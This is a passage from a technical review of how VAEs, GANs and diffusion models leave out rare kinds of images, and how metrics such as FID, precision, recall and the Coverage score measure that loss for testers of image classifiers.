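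A VAE can assign some density to an image that its decoder can't produce. In the common version, the decoder outputs the mean of a Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel, so every possible image has a density above zero. If the decoder's closest output is a distance d from a training image, the loss for that image is d²/(2σ²) higher than it would be for an exact match.

Suppose that every image of the 1% kind is at a distance of 10 from the nearest image the decoder can produce, and that σ is 1. Each of these images then adds 50 nats to the loss, or 0.5 nats averaged over the whole dataset. That is a much stronger incentive to cover them than the GAN's 0.0035, but it is finite, so a VAE with limited capacity may still leave them out.

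The noise that produces this density doesn't help a tester. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, noise with σ = 1 typically moves the image a distance of about 28, so a random noisy sample looks like static and would essentially never form the missing kind of picture. Testers therefore leave the noise out and search only the decoder's outputs, dec(z). As a result, an image can count as covered in the likelihood and still be far from everything in the search set. The teddy bears that Maryam and colleagues reconstructed with a VAE show how much a decoder's output can differ from the original image. Wong and Kolter prove that a VAE's search set comes close to real images under certain conditions, but a tester has to establish that those conditions hold.

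Limits on the latent vector can shrink the search set further. A number drawn from a standard normal distribution falls between −2 and 2 about 95.45% of the time, so the probability that ten independent numbers all do is 0.9545^10, or about 63%. Stutz and colleagues used this range with decoders that they had trained on vectors from inside it, so the limits excluded little of what the decoders had learned. If a tester applies the same limits to an ordinary VAE with a ten-number latent vector, the search can't reach about 37% of the latent probability. With 128 numbers, it can reach only about 0.26%.

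| Numbers in the latent vector | Probability inside ±2 | Limit needed to hold 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | ±2.80 |
| 128 | 0.26% | ±3.54 |

These percentages don't measure the share of real images that the search loses. A vector just outside the box often decodes to almost the same image as one just inside, so a box that holds little of the probability may still contain most kinds of picture. The loss is serious if the model has placed an unusual kind of image far from the centre, and a tester can't determine that from the percentages alone.

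### Separate pieces of data and continuous generators

A neural network used as a generator is normally a continuous function, so a small enough change to the latent vector makes only a small change to the output. The latent distribution usually covers a single connected region, and a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. If the generator can produce both a cat and a lorry, it must therefore also produce everything along some path between them. The real data may contain no such path, in which case the generator must either fill the gap with unrealistic images or stay on one side of it and leave out the data on the other.

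Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, prove a version of this for distributions with noise. Their result concerns superlevel sets, the regions where a distribution's density is at least some threshold λ. They show that if the noise is well behaved and the classes are far enough apart, then for some λ the superlevel set contains all of the underlying data and no connected piece of it contains more than one class.

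Their Theorem 2 covers a continuous generator whose latent distribution is a mixture of n_Z Gaussians (bell-shaped blobs), and data with n_X separate components. If n_Z is smaller than n_X, the real and generated superlevel sets have different numbers of connected pieces at that threshold. This holds for every continuous generator, so no training method can remove the mismatch. As a corollary, there is a point where the generator's density reaches the threshold but the data's does not.

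They illustrated this with three two-dimensional datasets: two interlocking half-moons, three spiral arms, and two circles, one inside the other. They sampled 1,000 points from each curve and added a little noise. They trained one set of models with a separate latent Gaussian for each curve and another set with one Gaussian too few. The models with too few Gaussians produced bridges between the curves, while the others generally kept the curves apart.

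In these experiments, the mismatch appeared as invented data rather than missing data. The divergences would suggest this result, because Jang and colleagues used reversible models trained by maximum likelihood, which penalises omissions heavily and unrealistic outputs lightly. In a GAN, leaving out a piece of the data incurs little penalty, so it may be the easier way to satisfy the same constraint, though this is an inference because they didn't test GANs.

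Bridges between separate parts of the data also cause errors. Jang and colleagues studied a defence called Invert-and-Classify, which replaces a suspicious input with the closest output of a generative model before classifying it. They moved points off the curves by a distance of 0.2 and measured how far the defence's replacement lay from the original point. For the half-moons, the average error was 0.647 with too few Gaussians and 0.148 with enough. Some of the improvement came from better starting points, because the method with enough Gaussians ran a search from each curve. But in one of their examples, the method with too few passed through the gap between the moons and settled on a point that belonged to neither. An adversarial search can also stop on a bridge, where it would report a false alarm.

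Giving each class its own cluster in latent space, or its own generator as Stutz and colleagues did, removes the gaps between classes but not those within a class. For example, people on foot and people in wheelchairs may share the label "pedestrian" and still form separate pieces of the data.

### What GANs left out in practice

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) give the clearest pictures of missing data in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, though developers have since improved on the GANs they studied. Those GANs were trained on photographs of churches and bedrooms. The researchers ran a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 object types, on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, and compared how much area each type took up in the two sets.

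Progressive GAN produced too few people, cars and fences in its images of churches, and too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps in its images of bedrooms. Bau and colleagues summarised such differences as a single distance, based on the averages and covariances of the pixel counts. For bedrooms, this distance was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for the newer StyleGAN. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so StyleGAN was still measurably off. It generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

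Area statistics can't show whether an object is absent or just drawn badly. To find out, Bau and colleagues took real photographs containing the under-represented objects and looked for the closest image the generator could make. Searching directly for a latent vector failed on the 15-layer Progressive GAN, even for images the generator had made itself. Those images have an exact match, so a poor match to a real photograph wouldn't have shown that the generator was unable to make it.

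They made the problem easier by splitting the generator into its first few layers and the rest. The later layers can make any image that the whole generator can, given the right input. So if the later layers can't make an image, the whole generator can't either.

1. An encoder, trained layer by layer, gives a first guess at the latent vector for the photograph.
2. The early layers turn this guess into an intermediate representation, which is the input to the later layers.
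3. An optimiser makes small changes at each early layer until the final image is as close to the photograph as possible, with a penalty for large changes.

On generated images, this reconstruction method recovered the original with a correlation above 99%. On real photographs, large human figures disappeared without smearing or distortion, and the reconstruction showed the scene as if nobody had been there. This kind of gap is hard to notice because a tester who looks only at generated churches would see nothing wrong with them.

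The evidence that the generator can't make these figures is strong but not conclusive, because the optimiser stays close to its first guess and its accuracy on generated images doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on real ones. A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the whole generator can make the image, since it may use an intermediate representation that no latent vector produces.

Rarity didn't fully explain the omissions. Bau and colleagues note that the church model left out people even though they are more common in the data than some objects it kept, such as fountains. The training penalty for omitting an object depends on how common the object is, but what the generator gains by omitting it also depends on how hard the object is to generate.

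Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, found that a generator can fail on whole classes. They replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a classifier on the generated images, and tested it on real photographs. If the generator had captured the data, the classifier should have done about as well as one trained on real images. The classifier trained on images from BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs, labeled 42.65% of the real photographs correctly, compared with 73.09% for one trained on real images. It labeled none of the photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas correctly.

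The score of zero means that BigGAN-deep's images of balloons didn't help the classifier recognize real ones, though the model may still have made some realistic balloons. VQ-VAE-2, a relative of the VAE, did better. The classifier trained on its images reached an accuracy of 54.83%, and no class scored zero.

Part of VQ-VAE-2's remaining shortfall came from how its latent codes were sampled. When Ravuri and Vinyals encoded and decoded the real training images, a classifier trained on the results reached 69.90% accuracy. The decoder could therefore produce images nearly as useful for training as the real ones, but random sampling didn't produce enough of the codes for them. A search over the same decoder's latent codes could in principle find more of these images than random sampling, if its limits on the codes were loose enough.

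They also measured the effect of tightening the limits on BigGAN-deep's latent vector. Developers often redraw any latent number beyond a chosen threshold, which improves the images but makes them less varied. The inception score in the table is higher when a classifier can label the images confidently.

| Largest latent value allowed | Accuracy on real photographs | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
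| 0.2 | 5.11% | 339 |
| 0.5 | 15.66% | 316 |
| 1.0 | 39.07% | 215 |
| 1.5 | 42.65% | 109 |
| 2.0 | 40.98% | 50 |

With the tightest limit, the images had the highest inception score but were almost useless for recognising real photographs. A tester who restricts the latent vector to avoid unrealistic failures may lose a lot of variety in the same way.

A later visual comparison, *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023), found more collapsed classes in BigGAN-deep, including odometers, space bars and typewriter keyboards. Plain BigGAN produced much more varied keyboards, although BigGAN-deep was more varied on some other classes. A newer or better-looking generator can therefore have gaps that an older one does not.

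### What newer GANs achieve

GANs have improved a lot since then. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trace mode dropping partly to the classic discriminator judging each image separately. A generator can then succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake, wherever that is easiest. The paper uses a "relativistic" loss, which scores each generated image against a real one. This keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator can't satisfy the loss by crowding its images into one area. Earlier theory shows that this loss has no local minima in which the generator has dropped modes. To stabilize training, the paper adds penalties that stop the discriminator's scores from changing too sharply.

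The R3GAN paper tested its relativistic loss on Stacked MNIST, a set of images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common modes. With the same penalties, a small network recovered 693 modes when trained with the classic loss and all 1,000 when trained with the relativistic loss. DCGAN had recovered 99 and StyleGAN2 had recovered 940. On photographs, the final model, R3GAN, had recall close to that of diffusion models.

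This is good evidence that mode dropping isn't inevitable in a GAN. But every mode in Stacked MNIST makes up 0.1% of the training data, and none is much harder to draw than the others. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a mode that makes up one image in 100,000, or to people in the background of a church photo. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) report in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that GANs trained on only a few examples still have mode collapse.

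Image quality has improved further since. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) describes GANs that train reliably at larger sizes. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) built on that work in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* and report a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 1.56 on ImageNet, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN. FID compares the overall statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) uses adversarial training to reach a still lower FID, about level with strong diffusion models that need many more steps. However, the main comparison by Hyun and colleagues gives only FID, and the table in the latent-rollout paper has no recall figures for several recent rivals. FID combines quality and variety in one number, so a tester can't use it to tell which rare kinds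 of image these models still leave out.

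## Why diffusion models still miss rare data

A diffusion model learns directly from every training image, so training penalises it more heavily than a GAN for leaving out a kind of image. Its samples can still miss rare kinds, because the training set contains few examples of them and the methods developers use to get better-looking images make them even rarer in the output.

### What an omission costs in training

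In each training step, the developer mixes a real image x with random noise ε to make a noisy image x_t, and the network predicts the noise. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, write the loss as the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

over all the training images, the noise levels t and the random draws of ε. Here ε_θ is the network's prediction.

Suppose wheelchair users appear in 1% of the training images, and the network has learned to restore only people on foot. Whenever an image of a wheelchair user comes up in training, the network predicts the wrong noise and the loss rises. A GAN's generator gets no such correction, because it learns only from the scores of its own images. In the idealised GAN, the penalty for dropping the 1% kind was 0.0035 nats, or 0.35 nats for each omitted image, however much those images differed from the rest.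 The denoising error has no such limit and grows as the missing images become less like the ones the network has learned to restore.

But the penalty shrinks as the images get rarer, as it does with a GAN, so a network with limited capacity may still learn the rarest kinds poorly.

In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) checked how often a diffusion model makes unusual images. They drew 50,000 samples from a model trained on ImageNet and measured in three ways how isolated each one was from real images. On all three measures, the samples had about the same mix of typical and unusual images as real photographs. But a model can make the right proportion of unusual images and still miss some kinds entirely.

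The model's own likelihood estimates also correlated poorly with how isolated a real image was, so a tester can't reliably find rare images by looking for ones with a low estimated likelihood.

### Recall on ImageNet

*Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares results for its own models with published results for other models that generate ImageNet images at 256×256 pixels. Recall here is k-NN recall, which counts a real image as covered if it is close enough to a generated one in a neural network's feature space.

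| Model | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | Flow, a close relative of diffusion | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Drifting models (four versions) | Single pass | 0.79–0.82 | 0.56–0.62 |

A drifting model makes an image in a single pass, like a GAN, but has no discriminator. Its training pulls generated images towards real ones and pushes them away from one another. If all the generated images crowd into one mode, the real images in the other modes keep pulling on them. Its recall of up to 0.62 suggests that BigGAN-deep's low recall came from its training rather than from generating in one pass.

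The recall figures in the table can rank models that researchers tested in the same way, but a recall of 0.6 does not mean that 40% of the data is missing. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the metric to real ImageNet photographs instead of generated ones, and recall levelled off at about 0.8 even with every class present.

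### The Image Retrieval Score

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a measure that they consider easier to interpret, the Image Retrieval Score. It has four steps.

1. For each generated image, find the most similar training image, using a neural network's features.
2. Count how many different training images turn up.
3. Estimate how many would turn up eventually if the model went on generating images forever. Many repeats in a small sample suggest that the total is low.
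4. Divide by the score that a separate set of real images gets, since real images don't retrieve the whole training set either.

In a test on a set of 7,465 ultrasound videos, a sample of 1,277 real test frames retrieved 1,159 different videos, which implies that real frames would eventually retrieve about 86% of the set. A similar number of generated frames retrieved only 692 different videos, which implies that generated frames would eventually retrieve 12.3%. The adjusted score is 12.3 divided by 86, or about 14%.

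On ImageNet, the best model tested was a large version of EDM-2, a diffusion model. It scored 77% on the new measure, while the smallest version scored 46%. Recall was only slightly higher for the large version, at 0.71 compared with 0.65.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that even the best model properly learned only 77% of the data, no matter how many images you draw from it. That conclusion is too strong for an adversarial search, because the third step assumes that the model makes every image it has learned equally often. If it makes some rarely, the estimate will count many of those as missing, though an optimiser might still reach them. The first step can cause the opposite error, because every generated image has a nearest training image, even if the two look little alike. The score is good evidence that diffusion models leave a lot out of ordinary samples, but weaker evidence about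 what they can't make at all.

### Copying where training examples are sparse

A model that has learned something about a rare kind of image may have learned only the examples in its training set. Merger and Goldt point out that a network that perfectly minimised the denoising loss on a finite training set would generate only copies of the training examples. Real networks generate new images because they don't reach this minimum, and they do so more easily where training examples lie close together.

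The theory starts with the neighbours of an image x, which are the training images within a fixed distance of it. If a randomly chosen training image has probability p of being a neighbour, then x has P × p neighbours on average in a training set of P images. When p is one in 100,000, a training set of 1,000 images gives an average of 0.01 neighbours, and a set of ten million gives 100.

Merger and Goldt analyse a simplified model that places a small blob of probability around each training image. As the number of pixels grows, the boundary between two regimes becomes sharp. In one, the expected number of neighbours grows, and the blobs overlap and fill in the space between training images. In the other, the expected number shrinks towards zero, and all the probability nearby sits on isolated training images.

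The researchers tested the prediction by training diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, starting with 1,000 images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second-nearest. The models copied isolated training images more often than those in crowded regions, and the same model could produce copies in one region and new images in another. They produced more copies of cars and lorries, which vary a lot, than of aeroplanes and ships, which often share a plain blue background. In a set of celebrity portraits, the models copied portraits of people in hats more than those of people without hats.

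Where training data is sparse, many different latent vectors may produce slight variations on the same few training photographs. If the developer also trained the classifier on those photographs, the classifier has probably learned to label them correctly. An adversarial search would then find no failure there, although the classifier might fail on a new photograph of the same kind.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. The effect weakened as Merger and Goldt enlarged the training set, and real models train on far more data. Using ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, Sehwag and colleagues deliberately generated images from sparse regions and checked them for copying. The generated images were on average 0.42 from the nearest training image, compared with 0.29 for real validation images. This is weak evidence against copying, since images from sparse regions should lie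 further from their neighbours anyway. Stronger evidence comes from the 500 closest pairs of generated and real images, which they inspected without finding any copies.

### How guidance removes atypical images

Most image generators take a condition c, such as a class label or a text prompt. Sampling from such a model directly often gives images that match the condition only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a widely used remedy that trades variety for quality. The network learns to predict the noise both with the condition and without it. During sampling, the developer exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. In the notation of Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, the new prediction is

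ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + w · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)),

where ∅ means no condition and w is the guidance weight. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and a larger weight pushes the image further towards whatever distinguishes the condition.

An older method, classifier guidance, uses a separate classifier to do the pushing. Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, write its target distribution as

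p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c | x)^s.

Classifier guidance multiplies each image's probability by the classifier's confidence in the condition, raised to the power s. By Bayes' rule, p(x | c)/p(x) is proportional to p(c | x), so classifier-free guidance with weight w targets the same distribution when s = w − 1.

A two-mode example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 99% of a model's pedestrian pictures show people on foot and 1% show wheelchair users. Suppose also that p("pedestrian" | x) is 0.95 for the people on foot and 0.5 for the wheelchair users. After guidance, the share of wheelchair users is

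0.01 × 0.5^s / (0.01 × 0.5^s + 0.99 × 0.95^s).

| Guidance weight w | Share showing wheelchair users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3.5 | about 1 in 490 |
| 7.5 | about 1 in 6,400 |
| 15 | about 1 in 790,000 |

Without guidance, a tester would expect 100 wheelchair users in 10,000 images, but only one or two at a weight of 7.5. The exact shares depend on the sampler, which applies the formula to noisy images at each step rather than to finished ones. No finite weight brings the share to zero, so a gradient-based search might still find a wheelchair, but random sampling at the highest weight almost certainly won't.

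Guidance removes the images that look least typical of their class, and a classifier under test may well fail on those images. This could help explain why Wiles and colleagues found generated images much easier to classify than ImageNet photographs.

Experimental results match the direction of the effect that the formula predicts. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) describes a test on ADM, an OpenAI diffusion model, with classifier guidance at strengths from 0.5 to 10. Image quality rose and k-NN recall fell as guidance grew stronger, but the Coverage score, another common metric, showed no clear trend. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that recall also fell in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, as the guidance weight rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Choosing the starting noise more carefully recovered some of the lost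 variety at every weight.

Guidance may also explain why published recall figures for the same model differ. Deng and colleagues report a recall of 0.57 and a precision of 0.83 for DiT-XL/2, while Dombrowski and colleagues measured a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.94. Stronger guidance would produce this combination of higher precision and lower recall, although the two measurements may differ in other ways too. A tester who wants to know what a search can reach should therefore measure coverage at the guidance weight the search will use. Lowering the weight brings back atypical images but also produces more malformed ones for people to check.

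### Prompts and faster samplers

When the search uses a text-to-image model, its results also depend on which prompts the tester tries. This is how Wiles and colleagues missed the Persian cats in snow.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured a similar gap in DeepFloyd, another text-to-image model. For several occupations, they built a balanced reference set by prompting the model for equal numbers of men and women. They then gave it the same prompts without mentioning gender. The Image Retrieval Score was only about 50% in every case, as one would expect if one gender were missing. For the prompt "human", the model generated only women.

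DeepFloyd could draw both men and women, since it made the reference set. The neutral prompts kept half of those images out of the sample, and a tester could recover them by writing better prompts. But this works only for differences that the tester thinks of and can put into words. Because the reference images were generated too, the experiment doesn't show which real photographs DeepFloyd can't match.

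Distillation may also reduce coverage. Developers often use it to speed up diffusion models, by training a faster model to reproduce a slower one's results in a few steps. The faster model is likely to inherit the slower one's gaps, including any that come from guidance during distillation. It might also lose modes that the slower model covers, but the recall figures in Singh and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels don't show this. Models made by two kinds of distillation had recall between 0.62 and 0.65, while ADM, which takes the full number of steps, had 0.63. The distilled models had clearly worse FIDs, so in this comparison they were worse mostly in quality.

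### Sampling rare images on purpose

If a model generates too few rare images, a tester can steer it towards them. Sehwag and colleagues do this by adding two adjustments to each denoising step. One pushes the image away from the typical features of its class. The other keeps the image realistic, using a network that distinguishes real images from generated ones.

Steering saves the most time on the most unusual images. Collecting 5,000 images from the most unusual range studied took one graphics processor 16.8 days with ordinary sampling and 2.8 days with steering. For a milder range, the times were nearly equal, at 1.99 and 1.88 days. Ordinary sampling eventually found the unusual images too, so the model could already produce them, and steering made them faster to collect.

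Singh and colleagues avoid training the extra network. They reverse the usual classifier guidance so that it pushes the noisy image away from its class. To keep the image recognisable, they apply ordinary guidance to the model's current estimate of the finished image. In their tests on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, ADM had a recall of 0.63 and an FID of 2.1. The earlier steering method raised recall to 0.68 but worsened the FID to 5.7. Their own method reached a recall of 0.67 with an FID of 4.2, or 0.65 with an FID of 3.0. Both methods improved recall modestly and reduced image quality.

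The guidance formula shows why steering can't fill a real gap. Reversing the guidance makes the exponent s negative. With s = −2, the share of wheelchair users in the two-mode example rises from 1% to 3.5%. But if the model gives wheelchair users a probability of zero, the product is zero for every value of s. A trained network rarely gives an exact zero, so a tester could try steering much harder. Sehwag and colleagues found that this produced malformed images. They suggest that the model represents real data poorly where it has seen few examples.

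Examples from outside the training set can help a diffusion model generate rare data. Wang, Belkin and Wang steer a model with examples of the images they want, even if developers never trained it to respond to that condition. They used this to generate particular bird species. A tester with photographs of wheelchair users might generate variations on them in the same way, but would first have to know that wheelchair users were missing. The tester could also run the detector on the photographs directly.

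Other methods are meant to make the images in a batch differ from one another. Many push similar images apart during sampling, which also makes them less realistic. *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya, 2026) proposes a gentler method called EDDY. It starts the batch from noise vectors chosen to be unlike one another, then applies forces between the images that are designed to disturb each image's own distribution as little as possible.

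The first test of EDDY used five equally common clusters of points and drew five samples at a time. Five independent samples cover an average of 5 × (1 − 0.8^5) = 3.36 clusters, and EDDY covered more. But independent sampling catches up with a larger batch, covering an average of 4.94 clusters with 20 samples. A tester who generates thousands of images therefore gains little from EDDY on common modes.

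Vinograd and colleagues tested EDDY on three text-to-image models, generating four images for each of 2,048 captions. EDDY gave better image quality than two methods that push images apart, with about the same variety. The researchers measured variety by how much the four images resembled one another, without comparing them with real photographs. Four pictures of pedestrians could score well by showing different streets, clothes and weather, even if the model can't draw a wheelchair.

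## Precision, recall and coverage scores

A tester has to compare a generator's images with real ones to find out what the generator leaves out. Most scores for this use features from a neural network to represent each image as a point, then measure how well the real and generated points overlap. They define overlap differently, and some can't be used to tell missing data from poor images.

### Why FID can't identify missing data

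The most widely used score is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It takes three steps.

1. Run a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, usually 50,000 of each, through Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Keep the 2,048 numbers that it computes for each image just before choosing a label.
2. For each set, calculate the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together.
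3. Calculate ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)), where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal.

With a single feature, this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose half the real images have the value 0 and half have the value 10, so the mean and standard deviation are both 5. A generator that makes only zeros gets an FID of 25 + 25 = 50. Now suppose all the real images are zeros, and the generator makes zeros and tens equally often. The FID is again 50, although the first generator never produces half of the real values, while the second covers all the real data but makes unrealistic images half the time.

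FID compares only means and covariances, so it can even be zero when a generator misses part of the data, as Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. Suppose 98% of real images have the value 0, 1% have the value −10 and 1% have the value 10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 2. A generator that draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has an FID of zero, but it misses both rare kinds of image, because fewer than one in a billion of its outputs lie beyond 9 in either direction.

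In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018), Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues found the same ambiguity in image data. They used the first five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the real data, and images from the first four or first six classes in place of a generator's output. The two substitutes had similar FIDs, though one was missing a class and the other had an extra one. They also compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with an FID of 49. One produced good images of only some digits, while the other covered all ten but produced poor images.

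### Recall as a probability

Researchers separate the two faults by measuring precision and recall. Let P be the distribution of real images and Q the distribution of generated ones. The support of Q, written supp(Q), is the region where the generator places its probability. Then

recall = P(supp(Q)), and precision = Q(supp(P)).

Recall is the probability that a random real image lies in the generator's support, and precision is the probability that a random generated image lies in the support of the real data. If we count near matches as part of the support, the missing mass is one minus recall.

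This definition suits adversarial testing because it ignores how often the generator makes each kind of image, and a search may reach kinds that random sampling almost never produces. If limits on the latent vector restrict the search to part of the generator's support, the search's true recall is lower than the generator's.

A finite sample doesn't determine where a distribution's support ends, however, so every practical score relies on some estimate of that boundary.

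### Precision-recall curves

Sajjadi and colleagues drew it by sorting images into groups. Their method also deals with a difficulty that the simple definition avoids: when two distributions share a support but have different proportions, it's unclear whether to blame precision or recall. They allow both answers. In their definition, Q has precision α at recall β if we can write

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P, and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q,

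where μ is a distribution that the two have in common, ν_P is the part of the real data that the generator misses, and ν_Q is the part of its output that is noise. Different choices of μ give different pairs of α and β, and the best pairs form a curve. For a list of possible outcomes ω, they prove that the curve consists of the points

α(λ) = Σ min(λP(ω), Q(ω)), β(λ) = Σ min(P(ω), Q(ω)/λ),

as λ runs through the positive numbers. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both equal to one minus the total variation distance. The highest recall anywhere on the curve is P(supp(Q)), the recall defined above.

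Suppose 99% of real pedestrians are on foot and 1% use wheelchairs. Generator A never draws a wheelchair, and generator B draws one in every 10,000 images.

| λ | A: precision | A: recall | B: precision | B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99.01% | 99.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 99% | 1% | 100% |

The difference that matters to a search is whether the generator can draw a wheelchair at all, and it appears clearly only at the far end of the curve, where precision is about 1%.

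To apply this to images, Sajjadi and colleagues pool the Inception features of the real and generated images and sort them into 20 clusters with k-means. They use the share of each set that falls into each cluster as P(ω) and Q(ω), and average the curves from several runs because the clustering is partly random. The average cluster holds 5% of the images, so a kind of image that makes up 1% will probably share a cluster with something common. If the generator drops that kind, the count for the cluster will barely change.

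They used the curves to compare seven types of GAN with the VAE, training each with 100 different settings. To summarise a curve, they took the highest value along it of

F₈ = 65pr / (64p + r),

where p is precision and r is recall. This weights recall much more heavily than precision. A companion score, F₁⸝₈, does the reverse. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the VAEs generally had lower precision or higher recall than the GANs, or both. This is what the training losses would lead one to expect, and Sajjadi and colleagues describe it as the first time a metric had confirmed the common belief that VAEs cover more of the data.

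The result concerns the bulk of the data, since F₈ is about 0.990 for both generators in the pedestrian example. So it suggests that VAEs drop fewer common kinds of clothing, but it can't show which type of model keeps rare ones better.

### Recall from nearest neighbours

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, returned to the simple definition and estimated the support directly. They argue that the clustering method can't reliably estimate the ends of the curve, because it compares how densely the two sets are packed. Their own method draws a ball around every generated image in feature space, reaching exactly as far as that image's k-th nearest generated neighbour. The balls together stand in for the generator's support. With N real images x_i and generated images g_j,

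k-NN recall = (1/N) Σ_i 1[‖x_i − g_j‖ ≤ r_k(g_j) for at least one j].

Here r_k(g_j) is the distance from g_j to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball around a real image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use k = 3, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. A larger k makes every ball bigger and so raises both scores.

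They tested the method on artificial data with known correct scores. The data had ten Gaussian clusters in two dimensions, five of which made up the real data. An imaginary generator covered one cluster, then two, and so on up to all ten, and the scores were correct every time. With two of the five real clusters covered, for instance, recall should be 40% and precision 100%, and with all ten covered, recall should be 100% and precision 50%. A useful score should pass this test, but it is an easy one, since the points have only two coordinates and each real cluster holds a fifth of the data.

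They then turned to photographs of faces. StyleGAN first converts the latent vector into an intermediate vector, and developers often pull this vector towards its average, a form of truncation that gives cleaner images. With the strongest truncation, every vector is the average one, so the generator makes just one typical face. Precision was then high and recall was zero. When the researchers relaxed the truncation, recall rose and precision fell, as they expected. With the clustering method, both scores rose.

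FID would have been a poor guide to the trade-off between quality and variety. Two of four StyleGAN setups had nearly equal FIDs, although one made good faces with less variety and the other made varied faces that were almost all of low quality. In a separate ImageNet test, BigGAN had very low recall for lemons and broccoli but quite a good FID. Images in those classes resemble one another closely, so a generator can miss most of their variety without greatly changing the mean or covariance that FID compares.

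Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also compared ways of truncating StyleGAN. Limiting the original latent vector gave a worse combination of precision and recall than limiting the intermediate one. Moving outlying vectors to the edge of the permitted region worked considerably better than discarding them, because it kept more of the extremes. A tester who puts a simple box around StyleGAN's original latent vector may therefore lose more variety than necessary for the same image quality.

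### The Coverage score

The size of each ball in k-NN recall depends on the generator's images. If the generator makes one image far from all the others, that image gets a huge ball, which may contain real data that the generator never produces.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, draw the balls around the real images instead. Their Coverage score is

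Coverage score = (1/N) Σ_i 1[‖x_i − g_j‖ ≤ r_k(x_i) for at least one j],

where r_k(x_i) is the distance from a real image to its k-th nearest real neighbour. It is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. The balls depend only on the real data, so a tester can calculate them once and use them for every generator.

To see the difference in a small example, take k = 1, with real points at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 and generated points at 0, 1, 2 and 20. The generator has missed the second group of real points and produced one stray point. The balls for k-NN recall are as follows.

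| Generated point | Radius | Real points inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 20 | 18 | 2, 10, 11, 12 |

Every real point lies in some ball, so k-NN recall is 6/6. Without the stray output, a single bad image, it would be 3/6.

Each real point has another real point at a distance of 1, so all six balls used for the Coverage score have a radius of 1. The balls around 0, 1 and 2 contain generated points but those around 10, 11 and 12 don't, so the Coverage score is 3/6. Naeem and colleagues also saw k-NN recall rise when they added distorted images to a StyleGAN's output, while the Coverage score hardly changed.

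Naeem and colleagues also worked out what a perfect generator should score. Suppose the real and generated distributions are identical, with large samples of equal size. Pick a real image and look at its nearest neighbours in the two samples combined. The image counts as uncovered only if the k nearest are all real. Each one is equally likely to be real or generated, so this happens with probability 1/2^k, and the expected score is

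1 − 1/2^k.

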